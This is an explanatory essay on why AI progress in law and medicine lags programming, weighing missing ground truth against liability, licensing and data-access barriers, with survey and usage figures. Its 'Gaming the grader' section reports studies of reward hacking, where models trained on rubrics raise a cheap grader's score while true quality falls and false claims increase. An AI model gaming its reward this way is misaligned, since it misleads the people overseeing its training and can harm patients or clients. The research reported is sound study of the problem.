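# Why AI Progress in Law and Medicine Lags: Missing Ground Truth or Institutional Barriers

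## What the lag is and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It has spread more slowly in law and medicine, although lawyers and doctors spend much of the day reading, writing and reasoning, which language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) do well. One explanation is that law and medicine lack an easy way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Programmers can test their code, but two good lawyers can disagree about a contract clause for years. A competing explanation is that the models are able enough but institutions hold them back, because hospitals and law firms keep their records closed, courts hold professionals liable for mistakes, and many tasks legally require a licence.

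Whether the lag comes from institutional barriers or missing ground truth matters to AI forecasters and policymakers. If rules are the obstacle, a legislature can remove them in a single session. If the obstacle is that nobody can easily tell which answers are right, changing the rules would put more unchecked answers into use without improving the models.

### Performance, adoption and autonomous use

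AI can lag in performance, adoption, or autonomous use. *Performance* is how good the AI's output is when someone tests it. *Adoption* is how much professionals use AI in their real work, and for what. *Autonomous use* means no licensed person reviews the output before it takes effect.

A model's performance, adoption and autonomous use can differ widely. Suppose a model decides on prescription renewals as well as a careful doctor does, and every clinic in a city uses it to draft replies. Its performance is high and its adoption in that city is complete, but if a doctor still reads and signs each reply, its autonomous use is zero.

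How far law and medicine lag behind programming depends on which of the three measures is used. Language models have passed written bar and medical licensing exams since 2023, so the two professions may not be far behind on performance, though exam questions come with an answer key and most clients' and patients' problems do not. The gap in adoption is moderate, and smaller than many people assume. The gap in autonomous use is very large. A programmer can let an agent (a model that works through many steps with little supervision) write, test and publish a change that no other person reads. In most places, it would be illegal for a model to prescribe drugs or represent clients with nobody signing for it.

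### Ground truth, licences and liability

Developers build a language model in two broad stages, first training it to predict the next word across a huge body of text and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at whatever the scorer rewards.

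Measurements of the lag therefore depend a good deal on how answers are scored. A programming task can be scored by tests that run in seconds, cost almost nothing and give the same result every time. A mathematics problem can be scored against the known answer. Researchers call an independently known answer the ground truth. Medicine has ground truth for some questions. For example, a biopsy usually shows whether a lump is cancer. For many other questions, medical researchers have to use a reference standard, meaning whatever a study treats as the true diagnosis, which may be only the agreement of a panel of doctors. In law, only a judge can settle whether a disputed clause holds, and most clauses never come before one.

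Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can judge a piece of work, and it matters during both training and use. Training-time checking scores the thousands of attempts from which a model learns. Use-time checking confirms one output before anyone relies on it, as when a lawyer looks up every case that a model's draft cites. Paying a lawyer for an hour to check a brief may be reasonable for one brief but impractical for ten thousand practice briefs.

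The institutional explanation rests on licensure, liability and limits on access to data, such as the privacy rules that cover patients' records. The following sections call these institutional friction, meaning barriers that would remain however able the model became. Licensure laws reserve certain acts to people who hold a licence. In the United States each state licenses its own doctors and lawyers, and doing legal work for others without a licence is the offence of unauthorized practice of law. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A patient injured by a doctor's carelessness can sue for malpractice, and if the doctor was following a model's bad advice, the court has to decide how much of the loss falls on the doctor, the hospital and the software's maker. Programmers face much less licensure and liability, since anyone may write and sell software, and the terms of sale commonly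 disclaim responsibility for faults.

### What models could do and what people use them for

The best-known measurement of the adoption gap comes from two economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) started with O\*NET, a US database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. They used other researchers' 2023 ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. The rating is 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. They then checked which of the feasible tasks appeared in work-related use of Claude in August and November 2025 often enough to count. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely count in full, and tasks on which Claude only assists count half. An occupation's "observed exposure" is the average over its tasks,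 weighted by the time each one takes.

For computer and mathematical occupations, 94% is feasible and 33% is observed. The report's text doesn't give both figures for law or medicine, but *How AI will reshape work*, a Euronews article (Yanatma, 2026), lists values from the report's chart. The chart's observed figure for computer work is 35.8%, slightly higher than the text's. The last column of the table divides the observed figure by the feasible one.

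| Occupation group | Feasible for a language model | Observed exposure | Observed as a share of feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 62% | 26.9% | 43% |
| Computer and mathematical | 94.3% | 35.8% | 38% |
| Legal | 89% | 20.4% | 23% |
| Architecture and engineering | 84.8% | about 4% | 5% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 59.9% | not listed | not listed |

Yanatma lists the seven groups with the highest observed exposure, the lowest at 18.2%. Healthcare practitioners are not among them, so their figure is probably below 18.2%.

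Law is almost level with computing on feasibility. Medicine is well behind, presumably because so much of the work consists of examining and treating bodies. Law's level of use is a little over half of computing's, which is a real but not extreme gap. The engineers' row is a reason not to explain that gap too quickly. Engineers can test a good deal of what they design, and most of them need no licence, yet they use Claude for a far smaller part of what it could do than lawyers do. Something other than missing ground truth and licensing must be limiting their use, perhaps the specialised drawing software they depend on.

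Massenkoff and McCrory do not try to explain why use trails feasibility. The possible reasons they list include model limitations, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a person to verify the output, which cover both of the competing explanations. Their example is the authorisation of drug refills, which the 2023 raters judged fully feasible but which never appeared in the Claude data. Legal constraints are a plausible cause because a refill is a fairly routine decision, but a pharmacy's software would also have to connect to the model, and the index does not separate these two causes.

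The half weight for assisted work further complicates the comparison. Lawyers who have Claude draft a document and then rework it themselves add half as much to the index as programmers who delegate the whole task. If all legal use were assisted, an observed exposure of 20.4% would mean that Claude was helping with about 41% of legal work. The index therefore mixes adoption with something close to autonomy, so a profession that must review everything will score low even if everyone in it uses AI.

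Usage data from a single company has other limitations, most of which probably make law and medicine look further behind than they are. Claude's logs don't cover the AI features inside a hospital's record system or a legal publisher's research service. They also record what people ask for but not who is asking, and Anthropic (2026) says in a later report on Claude usage that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. Computer and mathematical workers make up roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of US employment, so a rare legal task is less likely to reach the threshold at which it counts. Software also has to sort each conversation into a task, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that it tends to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. A lawyer's letter to a client could easily be misclassified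 this way.

The feasibility ratings are also dated, since they describe what language models could do in early 2023, assuming a model working alone could take in at most 2,000 words. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compared a version of the ratings with the share of workers in 141 occupations who report using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). They found that the ratings still account for about 54% of the variation in use across these occupations. Other factors, including rules, habits, employers' policies and the quality of the output, account for the rest.

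### What doctors and lawyers report

Surveys cover the use of every company's products, but the results depend heavily on the question asked. In late 2025, according to TechInformed's account of a Federal Reserve note, one survey found that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, another found that 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and a third found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it.

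For doctors, the newest large source is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February. Its headline figure is that 81% of physicians use AI professionally, but 9 points of that are physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The better figure for use is 72%, the share of the 1,342 physicians answering the question who said they currently use AI in practice for at least one of 17 listed purposes. That share was 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, so adoption has nearly doubled in three years.

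What the doctors use AI for matters as much as how many use it. The most common use is summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% use AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The doctors mostly use AI for tasks surrounding the medical decision, and they can check its output by reading it.

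In the same survey, about 35% of the physicians said they use AI every day, but the question was about personal use outside work, including chatbots and AI-assisted internet search. The American Medical Association reports no daily figure for clinical work. Daily use can be much lower than overall use. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in February 2026, 50% used AI at work but only 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

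Each quarter, for *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask a nationally representative sample of US workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In legal occupations, which include paralegals as well as lawyers, 17% said yes in the third quarter of 2024, 67% in the last quarter of 2025 and 53% in the second quarter of 2026. In computer and mathematical occupations, the figures for the same quarters were 54%, 73% and 78%, so law trailed computing by between 6 and 37 points. About one in a hundred US workers is in a legal occupation, so each quarter's sample probably includes few of them, and some of the movement must be noise. Over the four quarters to June 2026, the averages are about 61% for law and 73% for computing.

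British lawyers report heavy use too. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) describes a LexisNexis UK survey of more than 500 legal professionals in which 34% use AI tools every day and another 32% several times a week. At large commercial firms, 15% of lawyers say they depend completely on AI for their daily work. LexisNexis sells AI research tools to lawyers, and people who answer a survey about legal technology may well be keener on it than their colleagues, so these figures are probably too high. Even after a large downward adjustment, the share of daily users would be far above the 13% Gallup found in the workforce as a whole.

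Doctors and lawyers lag programmers in adoption but are ahead of the average worker. Adoption also varies widely within each occupation. Bick and colleagues report that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI at all. Neither missing ground truth nor institutional barriers explain this variation very well. Two nurses on the same ward work under the same licensing law and face the same shortage of clear right answers, so neither factor would explain why one used AI and the other did not.

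### Measuring autonomous use

None of these surveys measures autonomous use. A physician who accepts the model's suggestion at a glance and one who treats it as one hint among twenty could both tick "assistive diagnosis". The closest measurement comes from Anthropic, which rated how much of the decision-making users left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in its general-purpose products. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For blog posts, the median conversation in the general products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single instruction. A gap remained when the underlying model was the same. How much people delegate therefore seems to depend partly on the tool around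 the model, which neither missing ground truth nor licensing would explain. The scale covers only what happens during a session, so it misses any checking users do afterwards.

Doctors point to both explanations. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and efficacy. When asked to rank seven regulatory actions that would make them more likely to adopt AI, they ranked clear liability rules highest on average. They were not asked to rank validation against liability, and what people say would persuade them is weak evidence of what has held them back.

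The two causes should have different effects. A shortage of ground truth should hurt performance first, because developers cannot score the attempts a model learns from. It should also slow adoption wherever checking an answer takes about as long as producing one. Licensure and liability should limit autonomous use most and could leave performance unaffected. These effects may overlap, since closed records deprive developers of training data and an answer that nobody can check is hard to insure. The remaining question is which cause accounts for the lag in performance, in adoption, and in autonomous use.

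## The view that missing ground truth explains the lag

People who blame missing ground truth for the lag argue that reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's work. Computers can't easily score most legal and medical work, so models get far less useful training there than in programming or mathematics. Licensing and liability may slow progress further, but on this view, a model that could train on lawsuits the way it trains on code would soon be very good at them, whatever the rules said.

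### Wei's and Karpathy's conditions

The best-known version of the argument comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks, Wei points out, are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. For other tasks the reverse holds. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to learn whether the diet is good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Verifiability, in turn, depends on five conditions:

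- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast: a checker can judge a solution in a few seconds.
- Scalable: a checker can judge many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the checker's verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worst to best.

People can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. Checking code by reading it is tedious, but once a programmer has written thorough tests, a computer can check any number of attempts. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition.

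As evidence, Wei notes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also says, researchers rarely build benchmarks from tasks they cannot score. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks that AI could have failed.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*. He thinks an AI can practise a task if the task is resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (the AI can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Wei's list does not include resettability, which matters a good deal for law and medicine. A trial lawyer can't run the same trial again with a different opening statement, and a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.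 Old records only partly solve the problem, because they show what happened after the treatment the patient got, not what another treatment would have done.

Karpathy lists creative and strategic tasks among those where AI lags, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Many of these, such as writing novels or planning business strategy, require no licence, so if AI lags there too, something other than licensing must be holding it back.

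### How a score becomes a training signal

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the experiments described below, training goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 different fixes for the same bug.
2. A program runs the tests on each fix and gives it 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Say that four fixes pass.
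3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are), 0.43. Each passing fix ends up with about +1.7 and each failing fix with about −0.6.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the positive attempts become more likely and the negative ones less likely.
5. The developer repeats this with thousands of other bugs.

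A poor scorer disrupts training in step 3. If it gives all 16 attempts the same mark, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. If its marks are random, the updates push the model in random directions. If its marks partly reflect length, the model learns to write more. Wei's explanation of the law is that a network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of signal.

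A model in training also makes too many attempts for people to score for most purposes. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions with 16 answers to each, which makes about 320,000 answers to grade in a single pass. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each would need about 53,000 hours, or some 27 working years.

Karpathy says that without an automatic score, a developer has to rely on imitation or generalisation. Imitation trains the model to reproduce examples of expert work. The model picks up the experts' habits, including their mistakes, and the examples don't show which briefs won or which diagnoses were right.

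One hope is that skill at checkable tasks generalises to the rest. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of scorer. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, the untrained model won 4% of comparisons with a standard opponent. A copy trained on mathematics problems with an answer key won 30%. A copy trained on ordinary chat prompts won 61%, with its answers scored by a reward model, which is a model that has learned from human preferences to rate answers. So some skill carries over, but the gain levels off early, since an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions also won no more than 30%.

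The reverse comparison does not fit Wei's law well. The copy trained on chat, which saw no correct answers during this training, solved 79.2% of a set of mathematics problems, against 79.8% for the copy trained with the answer key. The answer key made a visible difference only on the hardest competition problems (14% against 12%). Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may already have learned something about correctness. Their models are small and their training runs short, so the answer key might matter more in the long runs at leading laboratories. Even so, the results suggest that a checkable reward is less necessary than the word "law" implies. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also reports that several published gains from checkable rewards shrink or disappear once the comparison gives each model the same number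 of tries and excludes test problems that may have leaked into the training data, though it still concludes that the method works.

### Four tasks scored on Wei's conditions

The table below gives four tasks 0, 1 or 2 points on each of Wei's conditions, where 2 means that the task clearly meets the condition. The points are rough judgements, and another person might well move several of them by one. (A change-of-control clause gives one side of a contract certain rights, often the right to end it, if someone buys the other side's company.)

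| Condition | Fixing a bug that has tests | Finding a change-of-control clause | Diagnosing appendicitis that surgery later confirms | Advising a client whether to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fast | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scalable | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Continuous reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Fixing the bug loses a point for noise because tests can miss faults, and another because a fix mostly either passes or fails. Finding the clause is nearly as easy to check. Lawyers will usually agree on whether a contract contains one, except in some oddly worded cases, and once they have marked up a few thousand contracts, a program can check any attempt immediately. This is the advance work Wei describes, and somebody has to pay for it only once.

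Appendicitis has a very good reference standard, because a pathologist can examine the appendix after surgery. A model can train on old cases quickly, but the number of cases is limited. The bigger problem is that this standard exists only for patients who had the operation. For patients whom doctors sent home, the records mostly show only that they didn't come back, and a model trained only on surgical cases would learn little about them.

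The settlement advice fails almost completely. Nobody learns what the court would have awarded if the client settles, or what another month of negotiation would have brought if the client goes to trial. Even sound advice can end in a loss at trial. The advice earns its single point because the case ends in a sum of money, so outcomes can at least be ranked.

Adding up the points treats the conditions as interchangeable, which they probably aren't, since a fast and scalable check is useless if it has nothing to do with quality. Still, the two legal tasks differ by six points, while clause-finding and bug-fixing differ by one. If Wei is right, AI should lag in some legal tasks and keep pace in others, so it makes little sense to speak of it lagging in law as a whole.

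### Checking during training and checking during use

A task can be easy to check in training and hard to check in use, or the reverse. A scorer used in training can be wrong fairly often as long as its errors average out, whereas a checking mistake in use hurts a particular patient or client. Appendicitis is much easier to check in training, where the surgical result is already on file, than in use, where the doctor has to decide before anyone has operated. A letter explaining test results to a patient is easier to check in use, because the doctor who ordered the tests can read and correct it in a minute, but no doctor will mark 320,000 of them for training.

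The most developed account of use-time checking is an economic model by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) The model gives each task two costs. The cost of having AI do the task is

cost to automate = H ÷ (K × (A + P))

where H is the amount of uncertainty the task involves, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private knowledge, such as a firm's own files. The cost of having a person check the result is

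cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where w is what an expert's time costs, t is the feedback delay (how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out) and S is the expert's experience. A firm gains from automating a task if the cost to automate is below the human wage. It can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below B, the most that it is willing to spend on checking. These two thresholds sort tasks into four zones.

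| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| AI costs more than a person | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Slow feedback raises the cost to verify because Catalini and colleagues count the wait until the outcome is known as well as the time an expert spends reading. During that wait, an error may still surface, and the expert who approved the work will have to answer for it. A compiler (the program that translates code for the computer) reports a mistake in milliseconds, while a badly drafted indemnity may do no harm for years. By their measure, lengthening the delay from one day to two years multiplies the cost by 730 for the same expert. Experience lowers the cost, since a seasoned expert can often foresee the result, but experienced people also charge more. A partner with twice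 the experience and three times the hourly rate costs 50% more.

In the model, computing power appears only in the formula for automating. In the simplified version, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply grows in proportion to computing power until it covers everything, while the share that people can afford to check stays the same. Catalini and colleagues call this difference the measurability gap. They expect firms to deploy a lot of unchecked work as the gap widens, because it is profitable. They argue that using AI to do the checking won't easily solve the problem, since a checker with the same training as the AI that did the work will tend to miss the same errors.

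The model is theoretical, and nobody has estimated its quantities for law or medicine. It also seems to exaggerate the effect of delay. Lawyers approve many contracts that no court ever sees, and their insurers spread the risk, so a two-year wait surely doesn't make a review hundreds of times more expensive. Delay is costly in the model largely because somebody is liable in the meantime, so part of the cost to verify is institutional, and the model supports the institutional explanation almost as much as this one.

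### Training with rubrics and model graders

The main objection to this view is that developers no longer need a single right answer, because a model can grade each attempt against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A mathematics answer key is a rubric with one criterion. In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a strong model read a reference answer to each medical question and turned it into 7 to 20 criteria, labeled from "essential" to "optional". In the simplest version, a cheaper model then checks which criteria an attempt meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

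Researchers compared several ways of training the same small model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The scores are for 1,000 conversations kept out of training. In the rubric versions shown here, the grader read the criteria and gave one overall mark.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
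| Model grader with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Model grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation performed worst, as Karpathy would expect, and rubrics clearly work. But the reference answer added about four points even with a rubric and about eight without one. Ground truth seems very useful but not strictly necessary.

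In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model without reference answers, human labels or stronger graders. They had the model compare pairs of its own answers, on the theory that a model can recognise a better answer more easily than it can write one, and they introduced the criteria one at a time so that the training target kept changing. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's short stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method raised the score by 14.6%, against 8.3% for a fixed rubric. However, Motwani and colleagues drew their 13 health criteria from HealthBench's own grading rubrics, so the training came fairly close to optimising directly for the benchmark.

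In law, *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides the quality of a Chinese legal answer into style, legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. Training against a separate reward model for each dimension improved answers on that dimension, and the reward models needed no reference answer when scoring. The style score measures how closely the text resembles real court documents, for example in how often it uses conjunctions, so a model could surely improve its score without getting any better at law. *LegalOne* (2026) describes legal models trained first on fully checkable tasks and then on rubric-graded ones.

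*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grade legal work by giving them 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions and asking which answer was better. The best grader chose correctly 86.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 91.8% of the time when it could also see a reference answer. It was weaker on understanding documents (81%) and on drafting (83%). Two people marking the same pairs agreed only about 80% of the time, so the graders may already be close to the limit of what anyone could measure. The pairs were easier than average, though, because Huang and colleagues kept only those with a clear gap in quality where a human checker agreed with the automatic ranking.

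Court records can also supply ground truth in bulk. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned about 24,000 Korean judgments into trees of issues, each with the court's conclusion, and used the trees as rubrics. Two groups of lawyers who graded with them reached an agreement of 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Strong models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74 and mostly erred by being too lenient. Training a model on the rubrics made its conclusions correct more often, but it also raised fewer of the relevant issues. The paper left out every case whose outcome depended on the judge's discretion, such as the length of a prison sentence within the legal range, so its method covers only the part of the law that has ground truth.

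### Gaming the grader

Defenders of the ground-truth view reply that a model trained against a grader learns to get high marks from that grader, which is not quite the same as doing good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and random noise. Random noise tends to average out over many attempts, but bias remains, so if a grader overrates long or confident answers, thousands of training steps will produce them.

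There is now quite good evidence that training on rubrics can raise a model's score without improving its answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader that cost 20 times as much marked the model's answers to a separate set of health questions. The two scores rose together until around step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap grader's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them, reduced the fall to about 16 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

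*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested how much a better grader helps. It measured what share of the criteria a model had newly satisfied, according to its training grader, were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

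But the strong grader solved only part of the problem. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model accordingly wrote longer answers that covered more ground and contained more false claims. This would matter a great deal in medicine or law, where a confident false statement can do more harm than an omission.

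These judges were models, and each configuration had only one training run, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The direction is probably right, because model graders are known to favour long answers and here they preferred the shorter ones. The result also casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains above, because about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's criteria rewards the presence of content and model graders did the marking. The human readers in Motwani and colleagues' experiment judged only the fiction.

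On balance, rubrics weaken the ground-truth view but don't refute it. They can provide useful rewards without a perfect answer key, and so far models have gamed them less when the graders were better. The main expense has shifted from marking every answer to writing criteria that cover what can go wrong, which still takes experts in law and medicine.

### What the view predicts for law and medicine

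If missing ground truth is the main cause, performance should vary more by task than by profession. Models should be about as good at finding contract clauses, or at making diagnoses that a later test confirms, as they are at writing code. They should be much worse at giving settlement advice or deciding how aggressively to treat a frail patient. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks should grow as developers apply more reinforcement learning to the checkable ones, and Motwani and colleagues say it has already widened. It should shrink wherever someone builds an answer key, for instance by linking old scans to later biopsies, even if no rules change.

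If this view is right, adoption should be highest for work that professionals can check faster than they can do it themselves. That fits the American Medical Association's finding that physicians use AI mostly for summaries and drafts. Autonomous use should come first where errors are quick and easy to detect. Loosening licensing rules should barely improve AI's performance, so AI should have the same weaknesses under permissive rules as under strict ones.

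Routine drug refills don't fit this view. Much of the decision is checking the dose, the date of the last visit and a few test results against a protocol, which a program could do in seconds. By Wei's conditions, refills should be among the first medical tasks to be automated, yet they never appeared in Massenkoff and McCrory's data on Claude.

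## The view that data access, liability and licensing explain the lag

The institutional explanation fits drug refills well. A pharmacist can dispense refills that a doctor has already approved, but a renewal after those run out generally needs a licensed prescriber's authorisation. Even if a model checked the dose and the test results perfectly, the patient would still have to wait for a licensed prescriber. Utah is testing AI for renewals, but a licensed practitioner there still authorises every request (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026).

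People who hold this view think that much other legal and medical work is in the same position.

### Invention, application and adoption

The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy, and they distinguish stages that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Application turns a method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and it spreads only as fast as organisations can change their habits, staffing and rules.

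These stages run at very different speeds. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a clear rise in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where errors do serious harm. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistics, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. They think safety is a major reason, because failures are harder to foresee in more complex models, as hospitals found with a tool for predicting sepsis.

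Learning is also slower when mistakes have serious consequences. The chess program AlphaZero became better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through much the same loop of trying, collecting data and trying again, but it took more than two decades because developers can't let a car crash as freely as they can let a chess program lose.

This fits law and medicine fairly well, since a doctor can't undo a wrong dose, while a programmer can usually undo a bad change in minutes. But much of the essay explains why adoption is slow everywhere, not why lawyers adopt AI more slowly than programmers. The 50 older tools are also weaker evidence than they look, because a simple regression often predicts about as well as a complicated model, and in those cases people had little reason to switch.

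### Closed and scattered data

US health privacy law lets a hospital use identifiable records to treat patients, collect payment and run its operations. If an outside company wants the records for its own purposes, such as training a general model, the hospital must normally get each patient's authorisation or remove whatever could identify the patient. One approved method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and every part of a date except the year. This also removes much of the information about the order of events and how long a treatment took to work, which a model would need to learn from the case. Some states add their own limits. According to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025), Utah's law on mental health chatbots prohibits the sale or sharing of identifiable health information in some circumstances.

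Lawyers owe their clients a duty of confidentiality, and many corporate clients add restrictions by contract. Attorney-client privilege keeps private communications between lawyer and client out of court, but a client can lose the privilege by sharing them with outsiders, so firms have good reason to be careful about what they upload and to whom. Developers can therefore train on judgments, statutes and published contracts but rarely on the memos and negotiations that produced them. Programmers, by contrast, have put a large amount of their working material on the internet.

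Even an organisation that wants to share its data may find it difficult. Hospitals and law firms keep their files in different systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Developers may therefore have to build and correct a product again in each sector, and in each organisation for complex tasks.

Restricted data access differs from liability and licensing because it can limit how well models perform as well as how much they are used. A model trained without records of negotiations will probably be worse at negotiating. The size of this effect is hard to know because developers can also buy de-identified records or pay doctors and lawyers to write examples.

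### Who pays for a mistake

To win a malpractice case, a patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. Since this standard is based on what doctors normally do, a doctor who gives the usual treatment rarely loses, even if an unusual one would have worked better.

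Suppose an AI recommends a treatment, the doctor follows or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Courts have decided very little about AI so far, but ordinary malpractice law suggests these results.

| AI recommends | Doctor gives | Doctor's position after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Usual treatment | Probably not liable |
| Usual treatment | Unusual treatment | Probably liable |
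| Unusual treatment | Usual treatment | Probably not liable |
| Unusual treatment | Unusual treatment | Probably liable |

A doctor's liability depends only on whether the treatment was usual, regardless of what the AI advised. A cautious doctor will therefore use AI to confirm the usual treatment and ignore it when it disagrees. But an AI that is better than the average doctor is most valuable when it disagrees, so the law removes much of the benefit of a very good model without forbidding anyone to use it.

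The person who signs off carries most of this risk. Silverboard told Medical Economics (2026) that several states hold a medical professional ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation. Many software vendors also write contracts that require a physician's sign-off and broadly disclaim liability. A researcher quoted in Physicians Practice (2026) likewise concludes that liability now falls mainly on physicians and hospitals. Most surgeons in that research were sceptical about holding manufacturers liable without a clear defect, though some wanted shared responsibility when a doctor had followed the AI properly. Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence, and perhaps for choosing or supervising an AI system badly.

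Lawyers are in a similar position. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments have legal support. If the filing cites invented cases, the judge can fine the lawyer, even if an AI system wrote the draft.

It is less clear how much all this slows adoption. The American Medical Association has told the White House that liability concerns make physicians hesitate to adopt AI, but it had a reason to stress the point because it was also asking for limits on physicians' liability. Liability can also encourage adoption. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that people may judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed or a cancer that the AI had found. If most radiologists come to rely on such tools, ignoring them could itself fall below the standard of care. Malpractice law might then speed up adoption instead of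 slowing it, though probably not soon, because courts usually also accept the practice of a respectable minority of doctors.

### Who may do the work, and who may own the practice

Laws on the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) prohibit people without a licence from applying legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances. They can usually give general legal information, but the line between information and advice is unclear. In some places, giving legal advice without a licence is a felony.

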